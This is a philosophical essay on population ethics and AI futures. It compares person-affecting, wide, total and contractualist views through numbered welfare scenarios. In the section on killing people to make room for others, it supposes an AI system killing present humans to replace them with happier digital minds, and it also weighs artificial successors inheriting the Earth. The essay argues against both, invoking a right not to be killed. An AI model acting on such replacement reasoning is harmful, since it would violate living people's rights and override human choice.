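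People just above the threshold are another difficulty. Suppose the threshold is 15. A government whose policy would leave a hundred people at 14 could remove all their complaints by giving them 2 more each, even though a different policy would have led to people at 80. The threshold matters less if the size of a complaint depends on the shortfall, since someone at 14 then has only a slight complaint. But this doesn't help the people at 20, who have no shortfall. Giving each generation a claim to as much as the one before wouldn't help them either, since they already have more than the people at 12 who made the decision.

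Magnusson accepts that rights may explain only some nonidentity cases and that we may need other principles for the rest. This is reasonable, but it means that the hundred people at 20 in the poorer version probably have no complaint on his account, and the nonidentity problem remains unsolved for them.

### Births into injustice

A right not to be born into bad conditions could also rule out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an enslaved couple who can't escape, so any child they have will be a slave. The child's rights would go unfulfilled just as surely as those of Kavka's slave child, but it seems harsh to say the couple do wrong by having a child. David Wasserman raises the same worry about parents who are poor or live in dangerous places.

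Accounts based on harm face a broader version of the problem, because every life contains some pain. Singh (2012) argues in *Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism* that Shiffrin's account supports the conclusion that it is almost always wrong to have children, though Shiffrin seems unwilling to draw it. Feng (2024) objects in *A Rights-Based Solution to the Non-identity Problem* that Harman lists pain alongside deformity and early death without saying how serious the pain must be. He argues that if the good in a life can't make up for the harm in it, having a child is never permissible.

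That overstates her view. Harman thinks the good in a life can justify ordinary harms, at least when any child we could have would suffer them too. More serious harms need a weightier reason, such as that the alternative would be tragic. She even thinks people may keep having children if they know that later generations will inevitably suffer from something as bad as the radioactive waste, because she regards the end of humanity as tragic for those alive to face it.

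Feng proposes a right to a reasonable chance of a life of normal quality. Parents who took every precaution have respected this right even if their child is unexpectedly born with a painful disease. This version of the right is also easier to apply to AI, because no government can guarantee that everyone born in the next two centuries will be free, but it can avoid policies that leave them little chance of freedom. But the enslaved couple can't offer their child a reasonable chance either.

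Hallie Liberto's account, also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, handles their case better. She holds that people wrong their descendants when they exploit them unfairly for their own benefit. Kavka's couple exploit their child by gaining a yacht from the child's slavery, but the enslaved couple don't exploit theirs. In the unfree version of the degraded future, the present generation seems to act like Kavka's couple, because it benefits from later people's loss of freedom. It is harder to call the poorer version exploitation, since later people are free and better off than those who supposedly exploited them.

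Magnusson keeps the stricter right and accepts that some people can't permissibly have children, through no fault of their own. He says we already think that people who can't care for a child shouldn't raise one, even if their incapacity comes from a traumatic upbringing. But somebody else can raise a child whose parents can't, whereas preventing a birth benefits no child. Magnusson's view is also much harder to accept for a whole society. Nearly everyone in history has been born into serious injustice, and a strict right against that would have required most past generations to die out.

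### Quiet extinction still has no victim

In quiet extinction, no one is born in pain, below a threshold or without freedom, and there is no one whose interests the last generation failed to weigh when deciding how later people would live. Harman thinks we have some reason to create every happy child we could, because of the good things the child's life would contain. But she thinks a couple who decide not to have such a child merely fail to do something good, and have nothing to justify or feel bad about.

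Floris's account of expected persons does not seem to make anyone a victim of the last generation's decision not to have children. He thinks that before the decision, later people already have moral status because they are likely to exist. But he distinguishes expected persons from merely possible people, and the decision leaves only the latter. The rights he mentions are also rights to such things as a sustainable environment and sufficient resources, and no one has to go without these if no one is born.

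## The view that a worse-off population should not replace a better-off one

Accounts of harm and rights give little basis for complaint to the hundred people at welfare level 20 in the poorer version of the degraded future, because they are healthy and free and would never have existed otherwise. People who hold a wide view agree that we need not create anyone, but they still think choosing that future would be wrong because a different hundred people could have lived at 80.

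Most people accept this view when it is applied to parents' choices about which child to have. Parfit imagines Clare, who can conceive a child now or wait two months. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease that does no harm until it kills the child at forty, but a child she conceives later will live to eighty. It seems clear that she should wait. Sarah differs from Clare only in that any child of hers would have the disease, and most people think it is permissible for her to have a child. If both women conceive now, they give their children the same forty good years. Parfit infers that Clare's mistake can't be anything she does to the child she has, and must have to do with the child she could have had instead. That child never exists, so it isn't obvious how he or she can affect what Clare ought to do.

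### Existence as a benefit

Parfit thinks a good life can benefit the person who has it, even though no one is worse off for never having existed. He thinks such a life is good because of what it contains, such as friendship. He compares it to a good weightlifter, whom we can judge by how much he lifts, rather than to a good sports team, which we have to judge against other teams. On his view, causing someone to have a good life gives that person an "existential benefit."

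He can then compare benefits to different people using his Wide Principle, which holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. The hundred people in the degraded future get 20 each from existing, and the hundred they replace would have got 80 each, so the degraded future benefits people less, although nobody has lost anything.

Another of Parfit's cases shows that we can go badly wrong by considering only the people who exist in both outcomes. In the first outcome, Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50. In the second, Mary never exists, Kate lives to 60 and Ruth lives to 25. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, we should prefer the second because Kate lives ten years longer, and ignore that Mary would have lived almost three times as long as Ruth.

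His principle goes further than the wide views described at the start, because it also treats the benefits that later people would have received as a reason against quiet extinction. Someone could reject this further claim and still accept his comparison between careful development and the degraded future. But they would need to explain why existential benefits matter when we choose between possible people but not when we choose whether there will be any people.

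Some philosophers give existential benefits less weight than ordinary ones. Parfit rejects this in favour of his No-Difference View, but the disagreement hardly affects our example, because careful development is better if an existential benefit has more than 1/300 of the weight of an ordinary one, the same cutoff as for Hendrycks's connectedness. Otsuka also disagrees with Parfit. He argues that it matters morally whether someone is worse off than she could have been, although he thinks the goodness of a distribution matters too, whoever the people in it are. Under careful development, only the present ten are worse off than they could have been, and only by very little.

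Even if the degraded future is worse, it might not be wrong to choose it. Boonin accepts that such an outcome is worse but denies that choosing it is wrong. Parfit answers that it is wrong to make things go much worse if we could do something else that would be worse for no one, violate no one's rights and have no other moral flaw. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't settle our example, because careful development is worse for the ten present people. Parfit deliberately sets aside the question of how much people must give up to stop things from going worse. To condemn the degraded future, he would also have to say that ten people should each accept a loss of 2 so that later people can have 60 more. This seems right when the loss is so small, but it might not be if they had to give up nearly everything.

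### Worse for whoever comes later

If existence is a benefit, the people at 20 have received a small one, which gives them nothing to complain about. In *Voices from another world*, Hare (2007) tries to show that something can nevertheless be worse for "future people". This could mean that particular people are worse off than they would otherwise have been, which isn't true in the degraded future. It could also mean that the future people, whoever they turn out to be, are worse off than the future people who would otherwise have existed. In this second sense, which philosophers call *de dicto*, the degraded future is worse for future people by 60 each.

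Hare's example is Tess, a state safety officer who introduces tough rules to make people wear seat belts. A year later, she finds that injuries in car accidents have become less severe. A critic points out that accidents depend on split-second timing and that drivers now spend a few seconds putting on their belts before setting off. Most of the past year's victims would therefore have had no accident without the new rules. Hare thinks Tess did her job anyway, because her job was to make things better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be. In Hare's view, it sometimes matters what would have happened to the person in your position, even if that person never exists.

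This resembles Wolf's proposal that we owe duties to whoever comes to fill a certain position, but Hare's version gives more importance to the decision-maker's role. Tess should be concerned with accident victims because she is a safety officer, and Clare should be concerned with her child because she will be a mother. A minister responsible for a country's long-term future might owe the same kind of concern to its later citizens.

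Boonin objects that Tess's job was to reduce the damage that accidents do. If it had been to ensure that accident victims ended up as healthy as possible, she could have succeeded by steering accidents towards healthier drivers. Similarly, a doctor with too many applicants could do what is best for "my patients" by accepting only people who are already well. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it weakens Hare's conclusion less, because the sick people whom the doctor turns away still exist and are still sick, whereas if we choose careful development, there is no one at 20 whom we have turned away.

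A more serious difference is that every driver in the state could have welcomed Tess's rule in advance, since any of them might have crashed. That may be why the rule seems fair even to the people who were unlucky. The people at 20 could not have had that reason to welcome careful development, unless we rely on the tiny chances of existing that Roberts uses in her argument about the slave child.

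Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, tries to give each later person an individual complaint. He starts from David Lewis's theory of what it means to say that something could have happened to someone. On Lewis's theory, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if some possible person who resembles Bob in the relevant ways is a plumber. That person is Bob's counterpart. Which resemblances are relevant depends on the context, and Meacham proposes four rules for pairing people when we make moral judgments:

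1. No one has more than one counterpart in another outcome, and no two people share one.
2. People who exist before the decision have counterparts with exactly the same history up to that point.
3. As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. If several pairings are still possible, we use one on which the outcome we are assessing does the least harm.

He combines these rules with the harm minimisation view. A person's harm under an option is the difference between the best that the person or a counterpart gets under any option and what they get under this one. The harm is zero if the person has no counterpart under that option. If careful development and the degraded future are the only options, each person at 20 has a counterpart at 80 and so is harmed by 60, for a total of 6,000. Careful development harms only the ten present people, by 2 each, so on this view we should choose it.

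In Parfit's case of a fourteen-year-old girl who could wait and give a child a better start in life, we naturally say that waiting would be better for her child. Meacham thinks his rules make sense of this reaction because they pair the child she would have now with the child she would have later. But a person at 20 might be unimpressed to learn that she "could have had" 80 only in the sense that somebody else would have had it. Meacham grants that critics might call his view merely "person-affecting-ish", and says we should judge the pairing rules and the harm rule together, partly by whether their verdicts are plausible. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it means the pairing gives no independent reason to think that the people at 20 have a complaint.

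### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Another approach explains why we should care which people come to exist without having any reason to add more of them. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to make people's lives go well are conditional on their existence. He compares them to the reasons that come from promises. If I promise to help you move house, I have a reason to help, but I have no reason to make promises just so that I can keep them. Similarly, I have a reason to ensure that if I create someone, that person has a good life. I can comply by creating a happy person or by creating no one. I fail only if I create someone whose life is bad, which gives us the procreation asymmetry.

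So far, this gives us no reason to prefer careful development, since everyone in the degraded future also has a life worth living. Frick therefore adds what he calls the selection requirement, which holds that if we are going to create a new person, and could create either of two different people, we have a reason to create the one whose life would go better. He supports this with another case about promises. Suppose I could promise something to Ann and do most of it, or promise the same thing to Ben and do all of it. If I am going to make one of these promises, I have a reason to make it to Ben. Neither has a claim to be promised anything, but I can compare how fully I would meet the claim each would have once I made the promise.

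Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise Frick's account but think it more plausible than earlier defences of the asymmetry. The account does answer the question that Parfit's principle left open, since a reason that is conditional on someone existing can favour creating a better-off person over a worse-off one without favouring creating either over creating nobody.

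The selection requirement is less secure. If Ann would have no complaint as long as I did most of what I promised her, it isn't obvious why I should prefer to make the promise to Ben. Frick answers that once people exist, we have reason to want their lives to go as well as possible, not merely to be worth living. If we create the better-off person, the world will be closer to how we would then want it to be. I think most people would accept this about Clare. Boonin and Heyd would not, because we would still be comparing what one person has with what somebody else would have had.

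### Matching equal numbers

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, sketches a procedure for comparing any two outcomes. The version he works out is wide, because it generally requires us to improve later lives even if different people will live them. It is also "hard", which Thomas explains as meaning that creating good lives can't justify harming people who exist independently of the choice. The procedure has four steps:

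1. Find the necessary people, who exist in both outcomes, and work out how much better or worse off they are in total.
2. Take equal numbers of contingent people from each outcome and compare their total welfare.
3. If one outcome has a surplus of contingent people and their lives would be bad, count that against it. If their lives would be good, count nothing.
4. Add the results and choose the outcome they favour.

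The surplus doesn't consist of any particular people. Thomas divides the contingent people's total welfare between the surplus and the rest. The natural way to do this is in proportion to their numbers, so that each contingent person counts as having the average welfare of the group.

In careful development, the ten necessary people have 10 each instead of 12, a loss of 20, and a hundred contingent people have 80 each instead of 20, a gain of 6,000. There is no surplus, so careful development wins by 5,980. It beats the miserable future by 8,480, because the later people there have −5 each.

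On this view, the present generation's sacrifice would not be justified if it produced more lives instead of better ones. Suppose that if present people each gave up 2 units of welfare, a thousand later people would live at level 20, and that otherwise a hundred different people would live at level 20. A hundred of the thousand are compared with the hundred different people and fare equally well, and the other nine hundred good lives don't count. This leaves only the present generation's total loss of 20, so it should not make the sacrifice. On a soft version of the view, it could choose either option.

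Thomas lets good lives in the surplus make up for bad ones. Otherwise, one slightly bad life could make it wrong to create a large and mostly happy population. He borrows Joshua Gert's idea that some reasons can make an act permissible without making it a duty, and suggests that good lives provide reasons of this kind. Meacham's rule is stricter. It forbids creating one person at 5 and another at −5 when we could instead create no one, because the unhappy person is harmed and the happy person's life doesn't offset that harm.

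Real decisions about AI are uncertain, and Thomas's method covers them as well. He shows that three principles settle what a theory says about risky choices once we know what it says about certain ones:

- It doesn't matter which state of the world, such as heads or tails, brings a person a given pair of results under the two options, so long as the chances are the same.
- Within each state, it doesn't matter which people get which pair of results, so long as the numbers are the same.
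- Adding more people with exactly the same pattern of interests doesn't change what we ought to do.

On the wide, hard view, we replace numbers of people and total welfare with their expected values. Suppose a pause in AI development would certainly lower present people's welfare by 2 each, but had only a one in ten chance of leading to a hundred later people with welfare of 80 instead of a hundred with welfare of 20. The expected gain to later people is 600, which exceeds present people's total loss of 20 by 580. The pause would be worth making as long as its chance of success was above one in 300.

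### When the numbers differ

A change in AI policy will nearly always affect how many people live, and wide principles are unclear when the numbers differ. We can use Frick's selection requirement to decide which of two people to create, but not to compare a hundred people with a thousand. Hare's approach is also unclear, because "future people" could be worse off on average but have more total welfare.

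Parfit proposes the Wide Dual Principle, under which an outcome is in one way better if it gives people more benefits in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. If two outcomes differ in only one of these ways, that difference decides which is better. A hundred people at 80 are better than two hundred at 40, since the total is the same and each person has more. When the two conflict, Parfit thinks that a slight advantage of one kind can't outweigh a great advantage of the other, and that the benefit to each person matters more than the total.

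The table compares careful development with five alternatives. Present people have 12 each in all of them, and none of the later people would exist after careful development.

| Later people in the alternative | Total welfare | Matching equal numbers | Pairing counterparts | Wide Dual Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 20 | Careful, by 5,980 | Careful, by 5,980 | Careful, by 5,980 | Careful |
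| 1,000 at 20 | Alternative, by 12,020 | Careful, by 5,980 | Careful, by 5,980 | Probably careful |
| 50 at 100 | Careful, by 2,980 | Alternative, by 1,020 | Alternative, by 1,020 | Unclear |
| 1 at 81 | Careful, by 7,899 | Alternative, by 21 | Alternative, by 21 | Careful |
| 100 at 80 and 100 at 1 | Alternative, by 120 | Careful, by 3,930 | Alternative, by 20 | Unclear |

Thomas's and Meacham's methods do not favor a larger, worse-off population over a smaller, better-off one. They would still favor careful development if the alternative were a billion people living at 20. They therefore avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with a very high quality of life. In Meacham's example, the choice is between ten people living at 100 and a vast number living at 1. Ten of the people at 1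 have counterparts at 100, so choosing the vast population does 990 units of harm, however many others there are.

Parfit hoped that his principle would avoid the conclusion too. He compares a million people at welfare level 1,000 with a hundred billion at level 1, and thinks the million are better off in the way that matters more. But Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, argues that even the best version of the principle can't avoid the conclusion, though it makes it easier to justify. The problem could arise through a series of steps. If a population of a hundred people at level 80 grows tenfold while everyone's welfare falls by 1 percent, the change looks like an improvement, since a much greater benefit to all outweighs a slightly greater benefit to each. After 436 such steps, everyone is at about level 1. Parfit conceded that his principle might serve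 as a premise in such arguments, and suggested that no increase in the total could make up for a great loss in the quality of people's lives. If so, at least one of the steps is not an improvement, though it is hard to identify which.

Smaller populations are a bigger problem for Thomas's and Meacham's methods, which rank a single later person at 81 above a hundred at 80 because they compare that person with one of the hundred and leave out the other ninety-nine. Even without the extra 2 for each present person, the single life would come out ahead by 1. Parfit's principle avoids this result because the benefits to all are nearly a hundred times greater after careful development. Fifty people at 100 are a harder case for his principle. Parfit found a similar choice hard, between some number of people at 100 and twice as many at 75.

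In the last row, the alternative has a hundred people at 80, as in careful development, plus another hundred at 1, whose lives are barely worth living. The proportional version of Thomas's formula treats everyone in this population as if they were at the average, 40.5, so it gives a large loss. Meacham's rules match the people at 80 in one population with those at 80 in the other and leave the people at 1 without counterparts, so nobody later has a complaint. Meacham's verdict seems better, because adding people whose lives are worth living, at no cost to anyone else, shouldn't count as a deterioration.

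Thomas's formula would support him if the same hundred people lived at 80 in both outcomes. They would then be necessary people, the hundred at 1 would be a surplus of good lives, and the alternative would be better by 20. Changing only who lives at 80 therefore moves the result by 3,950. This is surprising for a wide view, whose appeal was that it shouldn't matter so much which people exist.

### Better-off artificial successors

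None of these principles requires later people to be human. Meacham applies his view to all moral patients, meaning beings who matter morally for their own sakes, and these would include any artificial minds that had welfare. Suppose the later population could be either a hundred humans at welfare level 80 or a hundred artificial minds at 200, and present people fare equally well either way. A wide principle seems to imply that we should choose the artificial minds, because the humans would be a worse-off population taking the place of a better-off one.

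The argument has some force. We have already accepted that it would be wrong to create people at welfare level 20 instead of different people at level 80, even though those at 80 are strangers who would not miss their lives if they were never created. If it doesn't matter which humans come to exist, anyone who wants to give humans priority needs to explain why the difference between a human and an artificial mind should matter more. They might point to their attachment to human culture, or to a parent's wish for children. But these are reasons that people alive today have, and the wide principle would weigh them against the successors' much greater welfare.

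Hare's and Frick's accounts leave more room to resist. A minister with a duty to "future citizens" would have to include artificial minds only if they were going to be citizens. Frick's argument compares how well we could satisfy standards of the same kind, and someone could deny that a good life for a human and a good life for an artificial mind set the same kind of standard. Meacham's pairing gives as many beings as possible a counterpart, so each human at 80 would have an artificial counterpart at 200 and could complain of a loss of 120. This implication is stranger, because it is hard to imagine a happy person complaining that her parents had her instead of making an artificial mind.

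We should also be cautious because we don't know whether artificial minds would have any welfare, but Thomas's formula can favour a reckless choice. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the hundred artificial minds would be conscious, with welfare of 200 each, and a 99 percent chance that they would feel nothing. The expected number of later individuals is then one, with an expected welfare of 200. The formula compares this with one human at 80 and gives no weight to the other ninety-nine humans, because it counts them as a surplus of good lives. It therefore favours the artificial minds by 120, although the likely result is a world with nobody in it. Maximising total expected welfare would favour them only if the chance that they were conscious was above 40 percent.

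The formula counts no loss when there will very probably be no later people to enjoy the future. That is a strong reason not to use it by itself to decide whether machines should succeed us.

Wide principles are more plausible when we choose among artificial minds. If a company is going to create a conscious system, one design might have a life at 20 and another a life at 80. The worse-off system could not say that it would have been better off under the other design, because it would not have existed. The company would still have a reason to choose the better design, and it is the same reason Clare has for waiting.

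### Killing people to make room for others

Many people will suspect that this reasoning excuses genocide. Thomas's formula, taken as a complete account of what we ought to do, does imply that an AI system would do nothing wrong by killing everyone and replacing them with happier successors. In the earlier example, the system kills the ten present people, leaving them with 4 each, and creates a hundred digital people at 80. Compared with the degraded future, the present people lose 80 in total and the later population gains 6,000. The killings therefore come out better by 5,920, the same margin we would get by adding up total welfare.

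The view is hard, but that doesn't help. A hard view forbids harming people in order to add good lives, but the digital people aren't an addition if they replace a hundred humans at 20. If no humans were going to be born later, the digital people would be a surplus, and the formula would count against the killings by a margin of 80. So whether the system may kill the people alive today would depend on whether other people were going to live after them. That can't be right, since the ten have the same objection in both cases.

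Thomas acknowledges that other things might matter besides effects on people's welfare, and anyone who holds a wide view has good reason to include a right not to be killed. We can accept a wide principle for comparing the lives of people who might come to exist and still deny that living people must give up their lives to bring about the outcome it ranks higher. Parfit's principle about making things go much worse is also limited to cases where the better alternative violates no one's rights.

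Choosing artificial successors need not involve killing anyone. If the present people lived out their lives at 12 each and the same hundred digital people came afterwards, later welfare would be the same as with the killings, and the present people would have 80 more in total. Even Thomas's formula ranks this outcome higher. It ranks killing higher only when the living would hinder their successors, for instance by using energy or land that the successors could use better. But then a very small improvement could be enough. If killing the ten raised each of the hundred digital people from 79 to 80, the gain of 100 would exceed the loss of 80.

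Parfit separates the question of which outcome is better from the question of what we owe to the living. Suppose that either Jack will live to 70 and Jane to 80, or Jack will live to 71 and Sally to 60. Before any of them exists, it seems better that Jane should exist, even though Jack would live one year less. But suppose that Jack is now 70 and about to die, while Jane and Sally are still merely possible. We may plausibly think that we ought to save Jack, although he will live only one more year and the outcome will be worse. Parfit compares this to saving our own child instead of several children who are strangers to us. We can think this right without thinking it better that more children die.

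He also warns against taking this priority too far. If each generation gave itself small benefits that deprived later people of greater ones, the quality of life would keep falling, and together the generations might wreck the Earth. A right not to be killed avoids that danger because it protects the ten present people from a system that would replace them, without entitling them to an extra 2 each if that would mean later people live at 20 instead of 80.

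Living people can also have a complaint when nobody is killed. Suppose a government secretly sterilised everyone so that artificial minds could inherit the Earth. The children who were never born would have no complaint, and replacing them with artificial minds might be acceptable under a wide principle. But the people who had wanted children could object that the government had taken away a choice that was theirs to make.

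## The view that extinction is bad even if no one can complain

A wide view compares one later population with another, so it gives no reason to object to a generation that leaves none. People who accept the fifth response still think quiet extinction is bad. Some judge an outcome by what it contains, and think it can be bad without a victim. Others think that what is bad must be bad for someone, but that extinction is bad for the people who never get to live.

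### Adding up everyone's welfare

Arguments for an impersonal view often start from Parfit's two medical programmes. Only the programme for pregnant women would help children who will exist anyway, but Parfit thinks the two are equally worthwhile if each would lead to a thousand healthy children a year instead of a thousand disabled ones. On his No-Difference View, our reason to prevent a bad effect is equally strong whether or not preventing it would change who exists.

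This doesn't show that extinction is bad, since Parfit compares a thousand children with a thousand others. We need a principle that also covers different numbers of people, and the simplest is the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the most welfare. It ranks careful development first at 8,100, followed by the degraded future at 2,120, quiet extinction at 120, violent extinction at 40 and the miserable future at −380. On this view, quiet extinction is a disaster, 7,980 worse than careful development, and the degraded future is much better than no future. But the total view ranks the miserable future below violent extinction, which implies that it would be better for an AI system to kill the ten present people than to bring about a hundred lives at −5.

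Beard and Kaczmarek quote a principle that Parfit called the Simple View, which holds that anyone's existence is in itself good if their life is worth living, and that there is no upper limit to the good of adding such people. The lack of a limit makes the total view very demanding. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, asks whether preventing extinction is more like saving 8 billion lives, 80 billion or 625 quadrillion. The answer greatly affects how much people alive today should give up. Suppose a pause in AI development would delay by one year a technology that could prevent every death. At Bostrom's figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, the delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. The table shows how much the pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction to outweigh those deaths, if an extra life counts for as much as a death prevented.

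| Lives lost in extinction | Number | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 1 in 130 |
| People alive over the next ten generations | 80 billion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Everyone who could ever be born, on one estimate | 625 quadrillion | 1 in 10 billion |

No one could detect a change of 1 in 10 billion in the risk of extinction. Yet on the largest estimate, almost any sacrifice by the living would be worthwhile if it reduced that risk at all. Roberts calls this kind of conclusion fanatical. By the same reasoning, it could be permissible, or even obligatory, to make life far worse for everyone for the tiniest chance that our species survives forever.

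One reply is that we might not have to bring about an outcome even if it would be much better. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, assumes that the goodness of outcomes has some bearing on what we ought to do, but leaves open whether other things do too. We could think extinction enormously bad and still hold that there is a limit to what people must give up to prevent it. This limit protects the living from extreme demands, but the view still implies that it would be better if they made the sacrifice willingly, which many people will doubt.

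The total view also implies that extinction is bad only if the future would be good on balance. Mogensen notes that Parfit was inclined to think it would be, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good. The total has to include the welfare of animals and of any digital minds that have welfare. Some philosophers think our extinction could be desirable because of the suffering humans cause animals. In our example, suppose that survival would lead to either the degraded future or the miserable one. Survival then has a higher expected total than quiet extinction only if the chance of the degraded future is above 20 percent.

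### The infertility pill

McMahan thinks the total view leaves out why the missing lives matter. He considers Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that makes everyone alive as happy as possible but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's version, if many people refuse the pill, existing people have a welfare of 8 and a very large number of later people have a welfare of 10. If everyone takes it, existing people have a welfare of 10 and no one comes after them.

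McMahan thinks it would be worse if everyone took the pill, even though every existing person would gain. As Roberts reports his argument, the explanation must refer to the people who could have had good lives. It makes three claims about them:

1. They matter for their own sakes, and not only because their welfare would add to a total.
2. They matter whether or not they ever exist.
3. A good life would benefit them, so they miss a benefit if they never exist.

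Roberts accepts all three claims but thinks McMahan needs a fourth, that missing this benefit counts against an outcome even if the person never exists in it. She rejects this fourth claim in her loss distinction thesis.

McMahan could reply that the fourth claim is part of the best explanation of why the pill is bad. This reply has some force for people who already think the pill is bad. But they might be reacting to something else, such as the end of humanity, in which case the badness need not lie in anything that happens to possible people. Roberts also doubts that we can imagine the case properly, because it's hard to picture everyone being better off with no children to enjoy, their own or anyone else's.

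Another of McMahan's arguments doesn't start from a judgement about extinction. Suppose we could populate a distant planet with a vast number of people. Most would have good lives, but it is statistically certain that a smaller number would have bad ones. If the misery counts against populating the planet and the happiness counts for nothing, we must leave it empty. McMahan finds this unacceptable and thinks we would be required to populate the planet.

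Roberts agrees that we may populate it. Before we choose, each possible person has a much better chance of a good life than of a bad one. She compares this to a risky treatment for a child who would otherwise have a lifetime welfare of zero. A parent may choose the treatment even though it might leave the child with a life worse than nothing, since it will probably help a great deal.

This answer works only if the chance of happiness helps to justify the risk of misery, so the happiness of people who need not exist must matter morally. But Roberts can say that their happiness makes creating them permissible without making it a duty. If so, the planet case supports a right to continue the human race, and McMahan still has to show that stopping would be bad.

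He ends his paper with a dilemma about how strong the reason to create happy people is. If this reason is weak, our reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many of us believe, and so is our reason to create a better-off person instead of a worse-off one. If it is strong, people have a duty to have children much more often than most of us would accept.

The number of possible people helps with part of this dilemma. Suppose that benefits to possible people have a hundredth of the weight of benefits to existing people. A couple who decide against a child with a welfare of 80 then forgo a benefit that counts for 0.8, which the burden of an unwanted child could easily outweigh. The benefits to the hundred people who would live after careful development still count for 80 in total, four times the 20 that the present generation would give up. The degraded future would also be better than quiet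 extinction, because it gives a hundred people some benefit without making anyone alive worse off.

But at a hundredth of the weight, the forty extra years that Clare's child would have if she waited count only as much as about five months for someone who already exists. She may still have enough reason to wait two months, but using the lower weight means giving up the No-Difference View. The lower weight also doesn't remove the fanatical conclusion. With 625 quadrillion possible lives at stake, reducing the risk by 1 in 100 million would still justify a pause that led to 62 million deaths.

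### Claims to exist

A contractualist can't appeal to the total view, because people can object to a principle only on their own behalf. Finneron-Burns concludes that people who never exist can't object, but Beard and Kaczmarek argue that contractualism doesn't require this conclusion.

They first reject the reply that never existing is a burden because it is like having a life at zero wellbeing. Nearly everything we do affects who is born, so if never existing were a serious burden, someone could reject almost any principle, and almost nothing would be permissible.

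Beard and Kaczmarek's own proposal relies on Parfit's idea of an existential benefit. They argue that we should consider possible people in the outcome where they exist and are glad to be alive. A principle that lets us choose another outcome then denies them something good, and Beard and Kaczmarek don't see why burdens should give someone grounds for rejecting a principle if missed benefits don't. They note that we already consider the interests of a possible person whose life would be bad. Parfit might not have agreed. In his last paper he promised to return to the claim that a wrong needs a complainant, but he never did.

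Beard and Kaczmarek add that contractualists can rank claims to exist below the claims of existing people. This reduces the threat of paralysis but doesn't remove it, because whichever principle is adopted, some people who would have lived under another will never exist. Contractualists could say that claims to exist cancel out when equally many people would live equally well either way.

If people had claims of this kind, quiet extinction would be wrong when the alternative is the degraded future. The hundred people who would live at 20 have a claim to exist, and no one has a competing claim, because present people have 12 each in both outcomes. If the alternative is careful development, each later person's claim to a life at 80 competes with a present person's claim not to lose 2. The later person's claim is stronger if claims to exist have more than a fortieth of the usual weight.

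Contractualists compare claims one at a time, so they can't resolve McMahan's dilemma by appealing to the number of people who would never exist. If one couple's reluctance to have a child outweighs that child's claim to exist, the same is true of every other couple. A contractualist who wants to leave people free to remain childless would therefore have to permit extinction if no one wanted children. Contractualists can use claims to exist to object to extinction only when preventing it would burden each person very little.

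### Humanity as something worth keeping

Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art, a culture or a natural wonder. He thinks our reasons to prevent extinction come from this value rather than from possible people's claims. People who properly appreciate something with final value will be disposed to make sure it survives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler similarly thinks that humanity's value gives us a reason to extend the chain of generations under conditions in which people can flourish.

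If humanity has final value, we have a reason to prevent quiet extinction even if we can't find a victim. This reason also avoids the nonidentity problem because it doesn't depend on who would be born. As Finneron-Burns notes, humanity would be the same thing even if every person who had ever lived were someone else.

It is harder to say what has to survive. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can meet their physical needs but can't rebuild the population. Our species would still exist, but many people would find this as troubling as extinction. Mogensen imagines the opposite case, in which no human organism remains but there are billions of digital minds that descend from scans of human brains and have a psychology much like ours. We might hesitate to call humanity extinct in that case.

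People who want to conserve something that already exists will probably care how closely later beings resemble us. Mogensen suggests that others may care more about whether good values govern the future, and won't mind if our descendants become very strange for the right reasons. A utilitarian who adds up welfare doesn't need to consider either resemblance or governing values, because a hundred digital people with a welfare level of 80 each would be just as good as a hundred humans with the same level.

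Frick's argument gives us a reason to prefer the degraded future to quiet extinction, since the people at 20 live better than anyone alive today. But if humanity flourishes at 20, the value of humanity gives us little reason to insist on careful development. A stronger reason would have to come from something like Frick's selection requirement, or from the welfare of the later people themselves.

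### Debts to the past and unfinished work

Kaczmarek and Beard's argument that extinction would wrong our forebears has a similar structure. In their view, our forebears' sacrifices for posterity will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. The hundred people in the degraded future meet this condition, so the argument is a reason to prefer that future to extinction, but it isn't an objection to the miserable future on behalf of the people who suffer in it.

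Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it isn't clear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that Kaczmarek and Beard assume without support that existing is an important benefit. To illustrate the first objection, suppose the present generation accepts a welfare level of 10 each instead of 12 to make AI safe, and the next generation flourishes at 80 and then decides not to have children. The next generation has enjoyed what its parents sacrificed for. It could have wronged them only if they had also made the sacrifice for later generations, and even then a gift doesn't usually oblige the recipient to pass it on. The debt to past generations therefore gives us at most a weak reason to prevent quiet extinction.

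Jonathan Bennett rejected the idea that the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them, but he felt that it would be a shame if humanity ended soon, because that would leave long-term endeavours unfinished. Knutzen (2023) tries to turn this feeling into an argument in *Unfinished Business*.

Knutzen distinguishes the value of keeping something going from the value of making progress towards a goal. Art can be worth continuing, but it has no end point that artists are trying to reach. Science has a goal, a systematic understanding of nature, which each generation can bring closer. Knutzen compares this to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. The early runners are as important as the late ones, and they share in any victory, even if they don't live to see it.

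Knutzen doesn't think moral goals give us a reason to continue the human race. We ought to make the world just if people are going to live in it, but that isn't a reason for people to go on living in it. Feeding the hungry is more important than launching another space probe. But finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to continue the human race, while ending hunger isn't, because there would be no hunger if there were no people.

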